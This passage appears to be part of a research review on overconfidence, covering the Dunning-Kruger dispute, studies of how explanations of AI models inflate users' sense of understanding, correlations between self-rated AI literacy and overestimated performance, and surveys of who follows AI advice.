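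Lackner and colleagues inferred overconfidence from people's tendency to give wrong answers instead of saying "don't know", according to *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024), a commentary on their study. By this measure, overconfidence peaked at intermediate levels of knowledge, where attitudes towards science were also the most negative.

An earlier version of the work, *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019), describes how the peak arises. As people's knowledge increases, their "don't know" answers fall faster than their correct answers rise, so they give more wrong answers. In an invented example, one person taking a 12-question quiz gets 3 right and 2 wrong and answers "don't know" to 7. A better-informed person gets 7 right and 4 wrong, twice as many errors as the first person, and answers "don't know" to 1.

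Part of this peak may come from how the quiz sorts people. If the questions are true-or-false, someone who knows nothing and guesses every answer will score about 6 out of 12, which is in the middle group, while someone who knows just as little but always answers "don't know" will score zero. So a willingness to guess can put people in the middle group even if middling knowledge does not make anyone more willing to guess. LIP, the Portuguese physics laboratory that published a press release about the study, cautions that the measure might not work for surveys that penalise wrong answers heavily and that the study does not establish causation.

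The people most likely to follow popular science know a fair amount of science and are also the most overconfident, according to Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing*. Popular science might have made them overconfident, or confident people might enjoy it more. Researchers have since reported that readiness to follow AI advice also peaks among people with a fair amount of knowledge.

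### The Dunning-Kruger effect and the dispute over it

The beginner's bubble is different from the Dunning-Kruger effect, though popular accounts often merge them. The bubble is a change in people as they learn, which complete novices do not show, whereas the Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference between people who take the same test. Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that the worst performers on tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated themselves the most. Dunning's chapter *Dunning Kruger Effect* attributes this to a "double burden", in which the gaps in knowledge that lead people to make mistakes also prevent them from noticing those mistakes.

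Critics reply that ordinary statistical effects could produce the same graph. Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect* summarises their argument as regression to the mean combined with the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to rate themselves too highly. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include many people who did worse than usual. Their self-estimates reflect their usual ability, so they look inflated next to their scores.

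In an invented example, half of a large group have the skill to score 50 out of 100 on an average day, and the other half 70. On the quiz, luck adds 10 marks for half the people at each skill level and takes 10 from the rest. Everyone knows their own skill exactly but adds 5 marks when estimating their score, so the less skilled all estimate 55 and the more skilled all estimate 75.

| Score on the quiz | Share of people | Average self-estimate | Overestimate | Average score on a second quiz | Overestimate against the second quiz |
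|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 55 | +15 | 50 | +5 |
| 60 | 50% | 65 | +5 | 60 | +5 |
| 80 | 25% | 75 | −5 | 70 | +5 |

The lowest scorers seem to overestimate themselves by 15 marks and the highest seem to underestimate themselves by 5, even though everyone judges their own ability equally well and has the same small bias. The pattern disappears on a second quiz, where each person's luck is unrelated to their luck on the first.

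The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) makes a related criticism. The usual chart has test scores on the horizontal axis, and readers are meant to look at the gap between self-estimates and scores. The score is therefore part of both the axis and the gap. Even if people picked their self-estimates at random, low scorers would tend to overestimate and high scorers to underestimate.

Defenders can reply that although luck could produce the graph, it may not have done so. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) compared the two explanations using large samples and mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores. One model assumed that everyone was equally good at telling whether an answer was right, so any pattern had to come from luck and people's prior beliefs about their ability. The other assumed that low performers were worse at telling. The second model fitted the data better,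 which supports Dunning's explanation, although the models also gave a role to prior beliefs.

Other results favour the critics. The John Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game* describes a study by Han and Dunning of experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident on average, but apparently because they got more answers right, which does not require being better at recognising wrong answers. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes research showing that people with little political knowledge generally admit it. Low performers probably have somewhat less insight into their own performance on some tasks, but the famous Dunning-Kruger graph exaggerates the difference.

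The objection applies whenever researchers sort people by a test score and then use the same score to calculate how much they overestimate their knowledge. Lackner and colleagues' peak is open to a version of it, because they took both knowledge and confidence from the answers to one quiz. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* is open to it too. In that survey, average confidence passed 50 out of 100 among people who got only 3 of 12 answers right, some of whom were presumably unlucky. The financial-knowledge data don't have this problem because Sanchez and Dunning grouped people by age, though differences between generations could explain their results.

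Random assignment also avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues, Atir and Dunning (in their GPS experiments), and Withall and colleagues compared whole groups that differed only by chance before the lesson, so good and bad luck should have been about equally common in each group. The same is true of the experiments on the landing video and on jargon.

Studies that follow people over time can still mislead if researchers first select those with extreme scores. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* re-examined a finding that highly overconfident children maintained their performance on a repeated memory task better than less overconfident children did. The researchers reproduced the pattern but traced it to how they had selected the children and to regression to the mean. In Sanchez and Dunning's diagnosis task, the early surge appeared among beginners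 as a group, not a subset selected for extreme scores, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain it.

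## Experiments on how well people think they understand algorithms

None of those lessons was about AI. The closest experiments come from explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show people why a system gave a particular output. Researchers in this field have often asked users how well they understand a system after seeing such an explanation, and some have then tested the users' understanding.

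An explanation of one output tells someone about a single decision, such as that a missed payment counted against their loan application, whereas a lesson about AI describes how such systems work in general and how they go wrong. Users can see the explanation on the screen while they decide, but they have to remember a lesson. Both give people only a partial account of the system, and people may not notice how much is missing.

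### Predicting loan defaults

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's method to a machine-learning model. Participants played the role of private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. The model used seven features of each request, such as the borrower's credit history and number of dependants.

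The explanations were Shapley values, which show how many points each feature added to or subtracted from the average risk, here 32%, to reach a borrower's prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependants subtracted 7 points.

Shapley values add up exactly to the prediction, so they can look like a complete account of it. But they can hide interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose two models use only two features, and each row of this table covers a quarter of borrowers.

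| Borrower | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried, city | 20% | 0% |
| Self-employed, city | 20% | 30% |
| Salaried, countryside | 20% | 30% |
| Self-employed, countryside | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |

To explain the 60% risk for a self-employed borrower in the countryside, we start from the average of 30% and reveal the two features one at a time. Under model A, self-employed borrowers have an average risk of 40%, so revealing self-employment first adds 10 points and then revealing the countryside adds 20. In the opposite order, the countryside adds 10 and self-employment adds 20. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 15 points for each feature. Under model B, each feature adds 15 points in either order, so both Shapley values are again 15.

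The borrower therefore gets the same explanation from both models: 30 + 15 + 15 = 60. But under model A the two features raise the risk only when both are present, while under model B each raises it by 30 points regardless of the other. If the borrower moved to the city, the risk would fall to 20% under model A and 30% under model B. A reader who subtracted the countryside's 15 points would expect 45%, which is wrong for both.

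Chromik and colleagues let participants load more loan requests and try out imaginary ones. Comparing many borrowers in this way can reveal interactions between features. Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and all six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much.

Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 after exploring the explanations. They rated it again after explaining in writing how the model worked, after answering eight questions about what it would predict, and after seeing how many they had got right. A moderator supervised 40 participants by video call, and the other 107, recruited online, worked alone. Those who worked alone also gave a rating at the start, when they had seen only the predictions.

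| Average rating of understanding | Moderated (40 people) | Working alone (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of 8, and the group working alone averaged 2.66. Guessing would have given about 1.9, so both groups had learned something, but not much. In the group working alone, people felt they understood more after the explanations, but that feeling later fell below its starting level.

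Writing an account lowered the moderated group's ratings of their own understanding but hardly changed the ratings of people working alone, who had spent less than half as long exploring the explanations. Answering the questions didn't lower either group's ratings. Seeing their results lowered both groups' ratings, much as Withall and colleagues' readers became less overconfident after learning their test scores. Asking students to explain how a chatbot works may therefore not even make them less confident if they make only a half-hearted attempt.

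All participants saw the explanations before taking the test, so the explanations may have improved their predictions as well as their ratings. Ratings could also have risen because participants spent more time with the table. The low scores do not prove that the ratings were too high. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which features mattered most, and someone could know that and still be unable to say whether a borrower's risk was nearer 30% or 50%.

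### Reading too much into an explanation

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small et al., 2023) tested more directly whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. In the study, 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease. With each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. For example, one chart showed how heavily a model relied on each of seven measurements, such as blood glucose, but not whether a higher reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

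When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 64% of the time on average and reported 72% confidence, an overconfidence of about 8 points. When it didn't, they were right less than 39% of the time but reported 67% confidence, an overconfidence of more than 27 points. For two of the four kinds of explanation, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were clearly more confident than those who recognized that the explanation didn't support a conclusion.

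The second figure may be somewhat inflated. One of the unanswerable statements was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people would call that true from general knowledge, without thinking the chart had shown it. Xuan and colleagues also conclude that the easiest explanations mislead people most, but that conclusion rests largely on one harder kind of explanation, which people over-read less than the other three kinds.

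This is probably the finding about explanations that applies best to lessons, because a lesson leaves out far more than it includes. It also fits Atir and Dunning's finding that training on GPS made people more confident about material the training did not cover.

### Human experts and algorithms

People overrate their understanding of some things more than others. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) asked 400 people how well they understood the way a radiologist or an algorithm diagnoses osteoarthritis from a scan. People rated their understanding of the radiologist at 4.17 out of 7 and of the algorithm at 3.23. After they tried to explain the process, the ratings fell to 3.11 and 2.72. The fall was about twice as large for the radiologist, which suggests that people had overrated their understanding of the radiologist more.

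Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume a human expert decides roughly as they would. To test this, they had some participants first write about how they differed from a radiologist. These participants initially rated their understanding of the radiologist at only 3.25, but a similar exercise made no clear difference to ratings for the algorithm. In another experiment, on parole decisions, telling people they would be bad at predicting reoffending lowered their sense of understanding a judge, but not their sense of understanding an algorithm.

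*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a similar pattern in medicine, based on five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions and were reluctant to use algorithms, partly because algorithms seemed like black boxes. Brief explanations made people feel they understood the algorithm better and made them more willing to use it. Cadario and colleagues also ran online advertisements for an app that checks moles for skin cancer. When the advertisement added that the app compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, the share of people who clicked rose from 3.3% to 6.4%.

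These results complicate the claim about lessons, because many people start out feeling that they do not understand AI. Someone who rates their understanding at 3 before a lesson and 4 after it may have learned something and noticed, which is not overconfidence. The higher rating may even help if it stops them from rejecting a good medical tool in favour of a doctor whose reasoning they understand no better. After trying to explain a parole decision, people rated their understanding of the judge and the algorithm nearly the same.

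But people who rate their understanding of algorithms low may still be overrating it. Their ratings also fell, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, after they tried to explain the algorithms. When Meyers and colleagues had people only copy out text between ratings, the ratings fell by less than 0.2 points, although they concerned different subjects. A lesson could also lead people to start overrating their understanding. If people overrate their understanding of human experts because they imagine themselves in the expert's place, they may do the same with a chatbot that converses like a person, especially after a lesson that describes it as "reading" and "thinking". This is conjecture, since the experiments compared people with scan-reading and risk-scoring algorithms, not with chatbots.

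### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

Overestimating one's understanding of a system would matter less if learning about the system made its errors easier to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such learning helps in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula's predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. One version used just two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

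People who could see this version were better at guessing what price it would give, so by that test they understood it better. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Yet they could have spotted the error from the weight the formula put on bathrooms, which the researchers had used to choose the apartment.

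Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the figures on the screen distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula did no harm. In the fourth, a message pointing out the odd layout removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

Overconfidence does not seem to explain the missed errors. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who used a hidden formula with eight features. In the second experiment, there was no such difference, but people who could see a formula still corrected the error less.

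Lessons may not cause the same distraction, because they have usually ended by the time people check an output. But people who understand a system after a lesson could well still miss its errors.

Technical training did not reliably prevent these mistakes either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two tools for explaining models, one based on Shapley values, and surveyed 197 about such tools. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary, even these data scientists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data and the model.

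A later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), compared 119 machine-learning practitioners with and without access to such tools. Those with the tools were 17% less accurate about the data and the model, and spent about a fifth as long on the task. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. An explanation may make an answer seem good enough sooner. Similarly, Hong and colleagues' students asked for fewer symptoms after five minutes with a fact sheet.

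Ehsan and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups put unwarranted faith in explanations that contained numbers. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with a background in science or technology did somewhat better on questions about what the explanations showed, averaging 2.7 correct out of 4 against 2.5 for the rest. They were not reliably better at recognising what the explanations left out, and neither were people who said they knew more about machine learning, although few participants claimed to know much.

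These studies make it harder to assume that a short lesson would help when a degree had not. They do not show that training is useless, though. Professionals may have trusted the tools because the tools were built for them, and the comparisons by background did not assign anyone to be trained.

### Explanations that involve language models

Charts of Shapley values are hard to read, so developers now use language models to describe them in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining predictions on topics such as credit risk and heart attacks. Some charts came with a short text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the texts raised self-rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were larger among people who had seldom used such tools, and trust rose mainly among people who also felt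 they understood more.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the charts better. They acknowledge that the texts may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it. Either result is plausible for the participants who gained most, since they had the most to learn and were probably the least able to notice a misleading text.

Chatbots also explain why their answers are correct, though these explanations need not describe how the system arrived at the answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot, which was right on half of them. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.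 Participants rated their confidence in their own final answers, which is close to the kind of confidence the claim concerns.

| What came with the chatbot's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' final answers correct | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 4.7 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 5.4 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 5.5 |
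| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 5.7 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong. Confidence rose by more than half a point, while the share of correct final answers rose by only about 3 percentage points. Longer explanations had a similar effect in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Sources helped more, reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

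Discrimination (d′) was close to zero in every condition, ranging from about −0.3 to 0.2. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the chatbot's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. People would probably do better on ordinary questions. The chatbot's texts came from 2024 models, and current models may make different mistakes.

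Much of these explanations' effect probably comes from persuasion, since each one gives reasons to believe a particular answer. A lesson about how chatbots work doesn't do that, so there is little reason to expect it to make people accept more answers. It could even teach people to look for signs of error, such as contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures, 213 million out of about 430 million, come to about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random.

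## Correlations between AI knowledge and accurate self-assessment

Explanations of single outputs are only a rough stand-in for general knowledge of AI. Other researchers have measured what people know about AI, or believe they know, and compared it with how accurately they judge their own work. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known result, that people who rated their own AI literacy higher overestimated their performance more. The study did not test what these people knew about AI, but public accounts of it have described them as more knowledgeable. In Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", and WBUR (2026), a public radio station in Boston, attributed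 the overconfidence to people with "greater technical knowledge about AI".

### Twenty law-school problems

In the first study, 246 people in the United States tried 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) appeared next to each problem, and participants had to send it at least one prompt before answering. They rated their confidence after every answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had answered correctly. Then they filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their own AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

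On average, participants solved 12.98 problems and thought they had solved 16.50. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so participants would have done slightly better on average by pasting in each problem and copying the answer. Of the 246 participants, 145 described relying heavily on ChatGPT without questioning its answers. Participants' confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.62 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

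Participants may have had no reason to think hard about their estimates, so in a second study Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate ones. They also added a group who worked without ChatGPT.

| Average out of 20 | Score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
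| Study 2, without ChatGPT (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The promise of money did not make people noticeably more accurate, although the bonus was only 50 pence. The link with self-rated literacy also held among the people who used ChatGPT. It was strongest for technical understanding:

| Correlation of self-rated technical understanding with | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | 0.21 | 0.20 |
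| Estimated score | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Actual score | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Average confidence in each answer | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones | −0.10 | −0.21 |

With this many participants, chance alone would seldom produce a correlation further from zero than about 0.13. The correlation with overestimation was 0.21 and appeared twice at almost the same size, so it is probably real, but it is small. Differences in self-rated understanding account for only about 4% of the variance in overestimation. In the first study, participants who rated their understanding one standard deviation above average overestimated by about 0.8 of a problem more than the average participant.

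As in the Dunning-Kruger graph, the score is part of the overestimate, so anything that goes with low scores will tend to go with overestimation too. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study that includes an analysis of how Canadian adults rate their own test performance, avoids subtracting scores from self-estimates for this reason. We can check how much this matters here by splitting the correlation into its parts:

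r(understanding, overestimate) = [r(understanding, estimate) × SD of estimates − r(understanding, score) × SD of scores] ÷ SD of overestimates.

For the first study, this gives (0.17 × 3.72 + 0.06 × 2.88) ÷ 3.91 = (0.63 + 0.17) ÷ 3.91 = 0.21. Nearly four-fifths of the link comes from higher estimates and the rest from slightly lower scores. People who said they understood AI scored about as well as everyone else but gave higher estimates of their own scores.

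The bottom row of the table may matter more for lay oversight than overestimated totals do. In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding highly were worse at telling which of their own answers were right. The first study found the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. If the finding holds up, these people would have more trouble knowing which answers to recheck.

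Aalto University's press release also mistakenly calls the literacy result a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect. That effect concerns how well people do on the task, and self-rated literacy was almost unrelated to how well they did. Fernandes and colleagues did find that the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared among people using ChatGPT. They suggest that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how they had done.

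### A habit of rating oneself highly

The main objection to the literacy finding is that both measures in the correlation depend on people's opinions of themselves. Someone who tends to rate themselves highly will claim to understand AI and will also claim to have solved 18 problems out of 20, so the correlation could arise even if knowledge of AI has no effect on self-assessment.

Such a habit would not have to be very strong. If it correlated at 0.45 with both self-rated understanding and overestimation, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20 between them. The order of the questions could also have raised the correlation, because participants rated their literacy after the problems, and those who felt they had just done well with ChatGPT may have rated their understanding of it higher.

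Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overestimate their expertise. The group without ChatGPT could have helped test this, but the researchers didn't give them the AI literacy questionnaire. If people in that group who claimed to understand AI had also overestimated their scores, a general habit of overestimating themselves would be the more likely explanation.

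The weak correlations between practical application and overestimation, 0.05 in the first study and 0.09 in the second, do not decide between the two explanations. They seem to count against the objection, because a general habit of self-flattery should affect all three parts of the questionnaire. But Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate their grasp of mechanisms much more than their grasp of procedures. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has some evidence of how well they can use it, and much less evidence of how well they understand its workings. Technical understanding may therefore be where a habit of self-flattery shows most, and also where a short lesson would create an illusion of understanding.

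### Tests of AI knowledge

The objection matters more because people who rate their AI literacy highly generally don't do well on tests of it. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) developed a multiple-choice test and gave it to 514 adults in Germany. Verí, whose pooled figure included this study, reports that scores on the test correlated at 0.58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge but at only 0.04 with self-ratings, so the two tests evidently measure something that the self-ratings don't.

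*Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) reports a similar result among 212 engineering students in their first week of classes at the University of Louisville. The students answered 11 multiple-choice questions about generative AI and rated their own literacy. The correlation between test scores and self-ratings was 0.07, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

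The test was not very reliable. Its internal consistency was 0.53, where 1 would mean that all the questions measured exactly the same thing. An unreliable test weakens any correlation, but not by enough to explain why this one is so low. The self-ratings had an internal consistency of 0.77, and the usual correction, dividing the correlation by √(0.53 × 0.77), or 0.64, raises it only to 0.11.

Students with more experience of generative AI rated themselves higher than less experienced students did (68% of the scale compared with 60%) but scored lower (55% compared with 60%). The difference in scores is only about half a question, but someone going by the self-ratings would have expected the more experienced group to score higher.

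Self-ratings may match knowledge slightly better among teachers. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a test and a questionnaire built around the same framework. Correlations between parts of the test and parts of the questionnaire ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.39 among students, which would mean that those who knew less tended to rate themselves higher. But this result was not statistically significant, and the reported figures imply a sample of only about a dozen, so it adds very little evidence.

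Zhang and colleagues also grouped the teachers by their combinations of self-ratings and test scores. Of the 186 who had studied AI literacy before, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored around average or below, which the researchers call mild overestimation. They found no such group among the 102 teachers who had not studied it. This fits the claim about shallow education, yet the researchers conclude that earlier learning goes with fewer extreme mismatches and more balanced self-assessment.

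Both conclusions are uncertain. Among the teachers without earlier learning, 33 rated themselves about average and scored slightly below it, which makes them similar to the group labelled as overestimating. The study also sorted teachers by comparing them with one another, so it cannot show whether teachers in general overestimate their knowledge. Teachers who had studied AI may also have differed from the rest before they studied it.

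If self-ratings are such a poor measure of tested knowledge, the finding by Fernandes and colleagues is almost no evidence about people who actually know more. If self-rated understanding correlates at 0.05 with tested knowledge and at 0.21 with overestimation, the correlation between tested knowledge and overestimation could be anything from −0.97 to 0.99, so people with good test scores could overestimate their own performance the most or the least.

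Tests seem to predict how well people work with AI. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a 20-question test of generative-AI literacy. Scores on the test predicted how well 83 students did on tasks with a chatbot, while self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did not. According to Verí, this analysis accounted for the students' earlier performance and their ability to read charts. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, middle-school students' self-ratings also failed to predict their performance or how carefully they used a chatbot.

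People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge may also be more cautious about AI. Verí describes a survey by Klein-Avraham and colleagues of 800 adults in Israel, in which people who scored higher on two kinds of AI knowledge trusted generative AI less. One kind was about how we can know whether AI output is sound, and the other was about AI's place in society. This finding conflicts with the idea that learning about AI simply makes people more trusting, but less trusting people are not necessarily better at spotting errors.

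None of these studies tested people's knowledge of AI and then measured how well their confidence matched their accuracy in judging AI outputs. Das et al. and Zhang et al. come closest, but they compared people's self-ratings with their scores on a quiz about AI. A student who overrates their knowledge of how chatbots work may still judge a chatbot's answers well.

### Using AI and knowing about AI

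Headlines about the law-school problems conflated the finding about AI literacy with a finding that people overestimate how well they do when ChatGPT helps them. Only the literacy finding is relevant to whether education makes people overconfident, and the finding about ChatGPT use is less clear than it looks.

Fernandes and colleagues had no group without AI in their first study, so they compared their participants with 3,543 people who had tried the same problems unaided for Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths. In their statistical model, the bias towards overestimation was about twice as large with ChatGPT. In the second study, though, people overestimated their scores by 3.91 problems without ChatGPT and by 3.82 with it. ChatGPT seems to have raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged.

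The second comparison is better, because both groups took part in the same study and were given the same promise of payment. But the researchers do not say that they assigned people to the groups at random. They also excluded 48 people, most of them for finishing too quickly, and 43 of the 48 came from the group without ChatGPT. Even with these weaknesses, the comparison gives little reason to think that using ChatGPT made people overestimate more.

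People working alone overrate their own reasoning, but participants who used ChatGPT may mostly have overrated ChatGPT. After the first study, they guessed on average that they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT and that it would have solved nearly 18 by itself, although a few impossible answers above 20 must have inflated the ChatGPT average. Their estimate of their joint score was much closer to their guess about ChatGPT than to their guess about themselves.

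The size of the overestimate therefore depends heavily on the model. A current model would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so a participant who copied its answers and guessed a score of 17 out of 20 would underestimate their score, despite being no better at judging answers.

Using AI can also mislead people about how much they have learned. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested four versions of a chatbot on 85 participants, who each used one version to study an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People who used the standard version felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A version that gave guided hints led to the largest learning gains. People's sense of how much they understood matched their test results most closely in a version they found more demanding. The experiment shows that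 a chatbot's design affects both learning and self-assessment, but because all four groups used AI, it doesn't show whether people would have judged themselves better without it.

Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, including a comparison group without AI. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the comparison group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), earlier research found that students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not notice that they later did worse unaided. Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and remained higher after the AI was removed.

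A student can mistake a chatbot's work for their own learning without having been taught how chatbots work. A lesson that warned students about this mistake might even make their self-estimates more accurate. A study finding that heavy AI users are overconfident is therefore not evidence that education about AI made them so.

### Cause, experience and personality

Even if tested knowledge correlated with overestimation, that would not show which came first, because confident people may be more likely to study AI.

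Experience with AI could also produce the correlation. Das and colleagues suggest that frequent use builds confidence without building understanding, which would fit their students' self-ratings and test scores. If so, someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year but never had a lesson might claim technical understanding and overestimate their work with it. The data would also fit if confident students use AI more and see less need to study how it works.

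The kind of experience may matter more than the amount. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had encountered invented citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never encountered one. The paper suggests that students start checking after encountering invented citations. That is plausible, but students who check more will also find more invented citations. The survey questioned students only once and relied on self-reports.

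Personality is easier to control for. Researchers could measure how far each participant overestimates their score on a task done without AI, then see whether AI literacy still predicts overestimation among people with the same general tendency to overestimate. They could also test participants' knowledge of AI before the task instead of asking them to rate it afterward. If the correlation remained, a habit of rating oneself highly would no longer explain it. Showing that learning about AI causes overconfidence would still require randomly assigning people to a lesson on it.

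## Surveys of who follows AI advice most readily

The correlations between self-rated AI literacy and overestimation assume a straight line, so they could miss a difference between the effects of a little knowledge and a lot. Sanchez and Dunning's beginners were cautious at first, then quickly became overconfident. If learning about AI follows the same course, people who know a little should follow its advice most readily, while those who know nothing distrust it and those who know a lot recognise its limits. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this prediction in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* and reported that it was correct.

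### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

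The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1 and estimated how often people with different scores changed their answers after receiving AI advice.

| Share of answers changed after AI advice | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |

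All four estimates rise and then fall, as the theory predicts. However, they count switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they do not measure over-reliance. There were only two possible answers, so advice that was right half the time was no better than guessing. Participants did little better, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds. Someone who is right half the time and switches regardless of whether the advice is right will, on average, get as many answers right as if they had not switched. A switching rate of 25% is therefore not clearly worse than one of 16%.

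The results look different on the measure that matters, which is whether people switched at the right times. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at judging when to switch.

The experiment also did not measure overconfidence. Horowitz and Kahn treated practice scores as a sign of self-confidence instead of asking people how sure they were. They theorize that people with a little knowledge put too much confidence in the AI. People who are overconfident in their own judgement should switch less, as in the study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that Koch cites.

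### What the background score measured

Knowledge made up only a fifth of the score. It came from two quiz questions so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both fully correctly. The 16% figure for the top of the knowledge scale applies to people like these 25.

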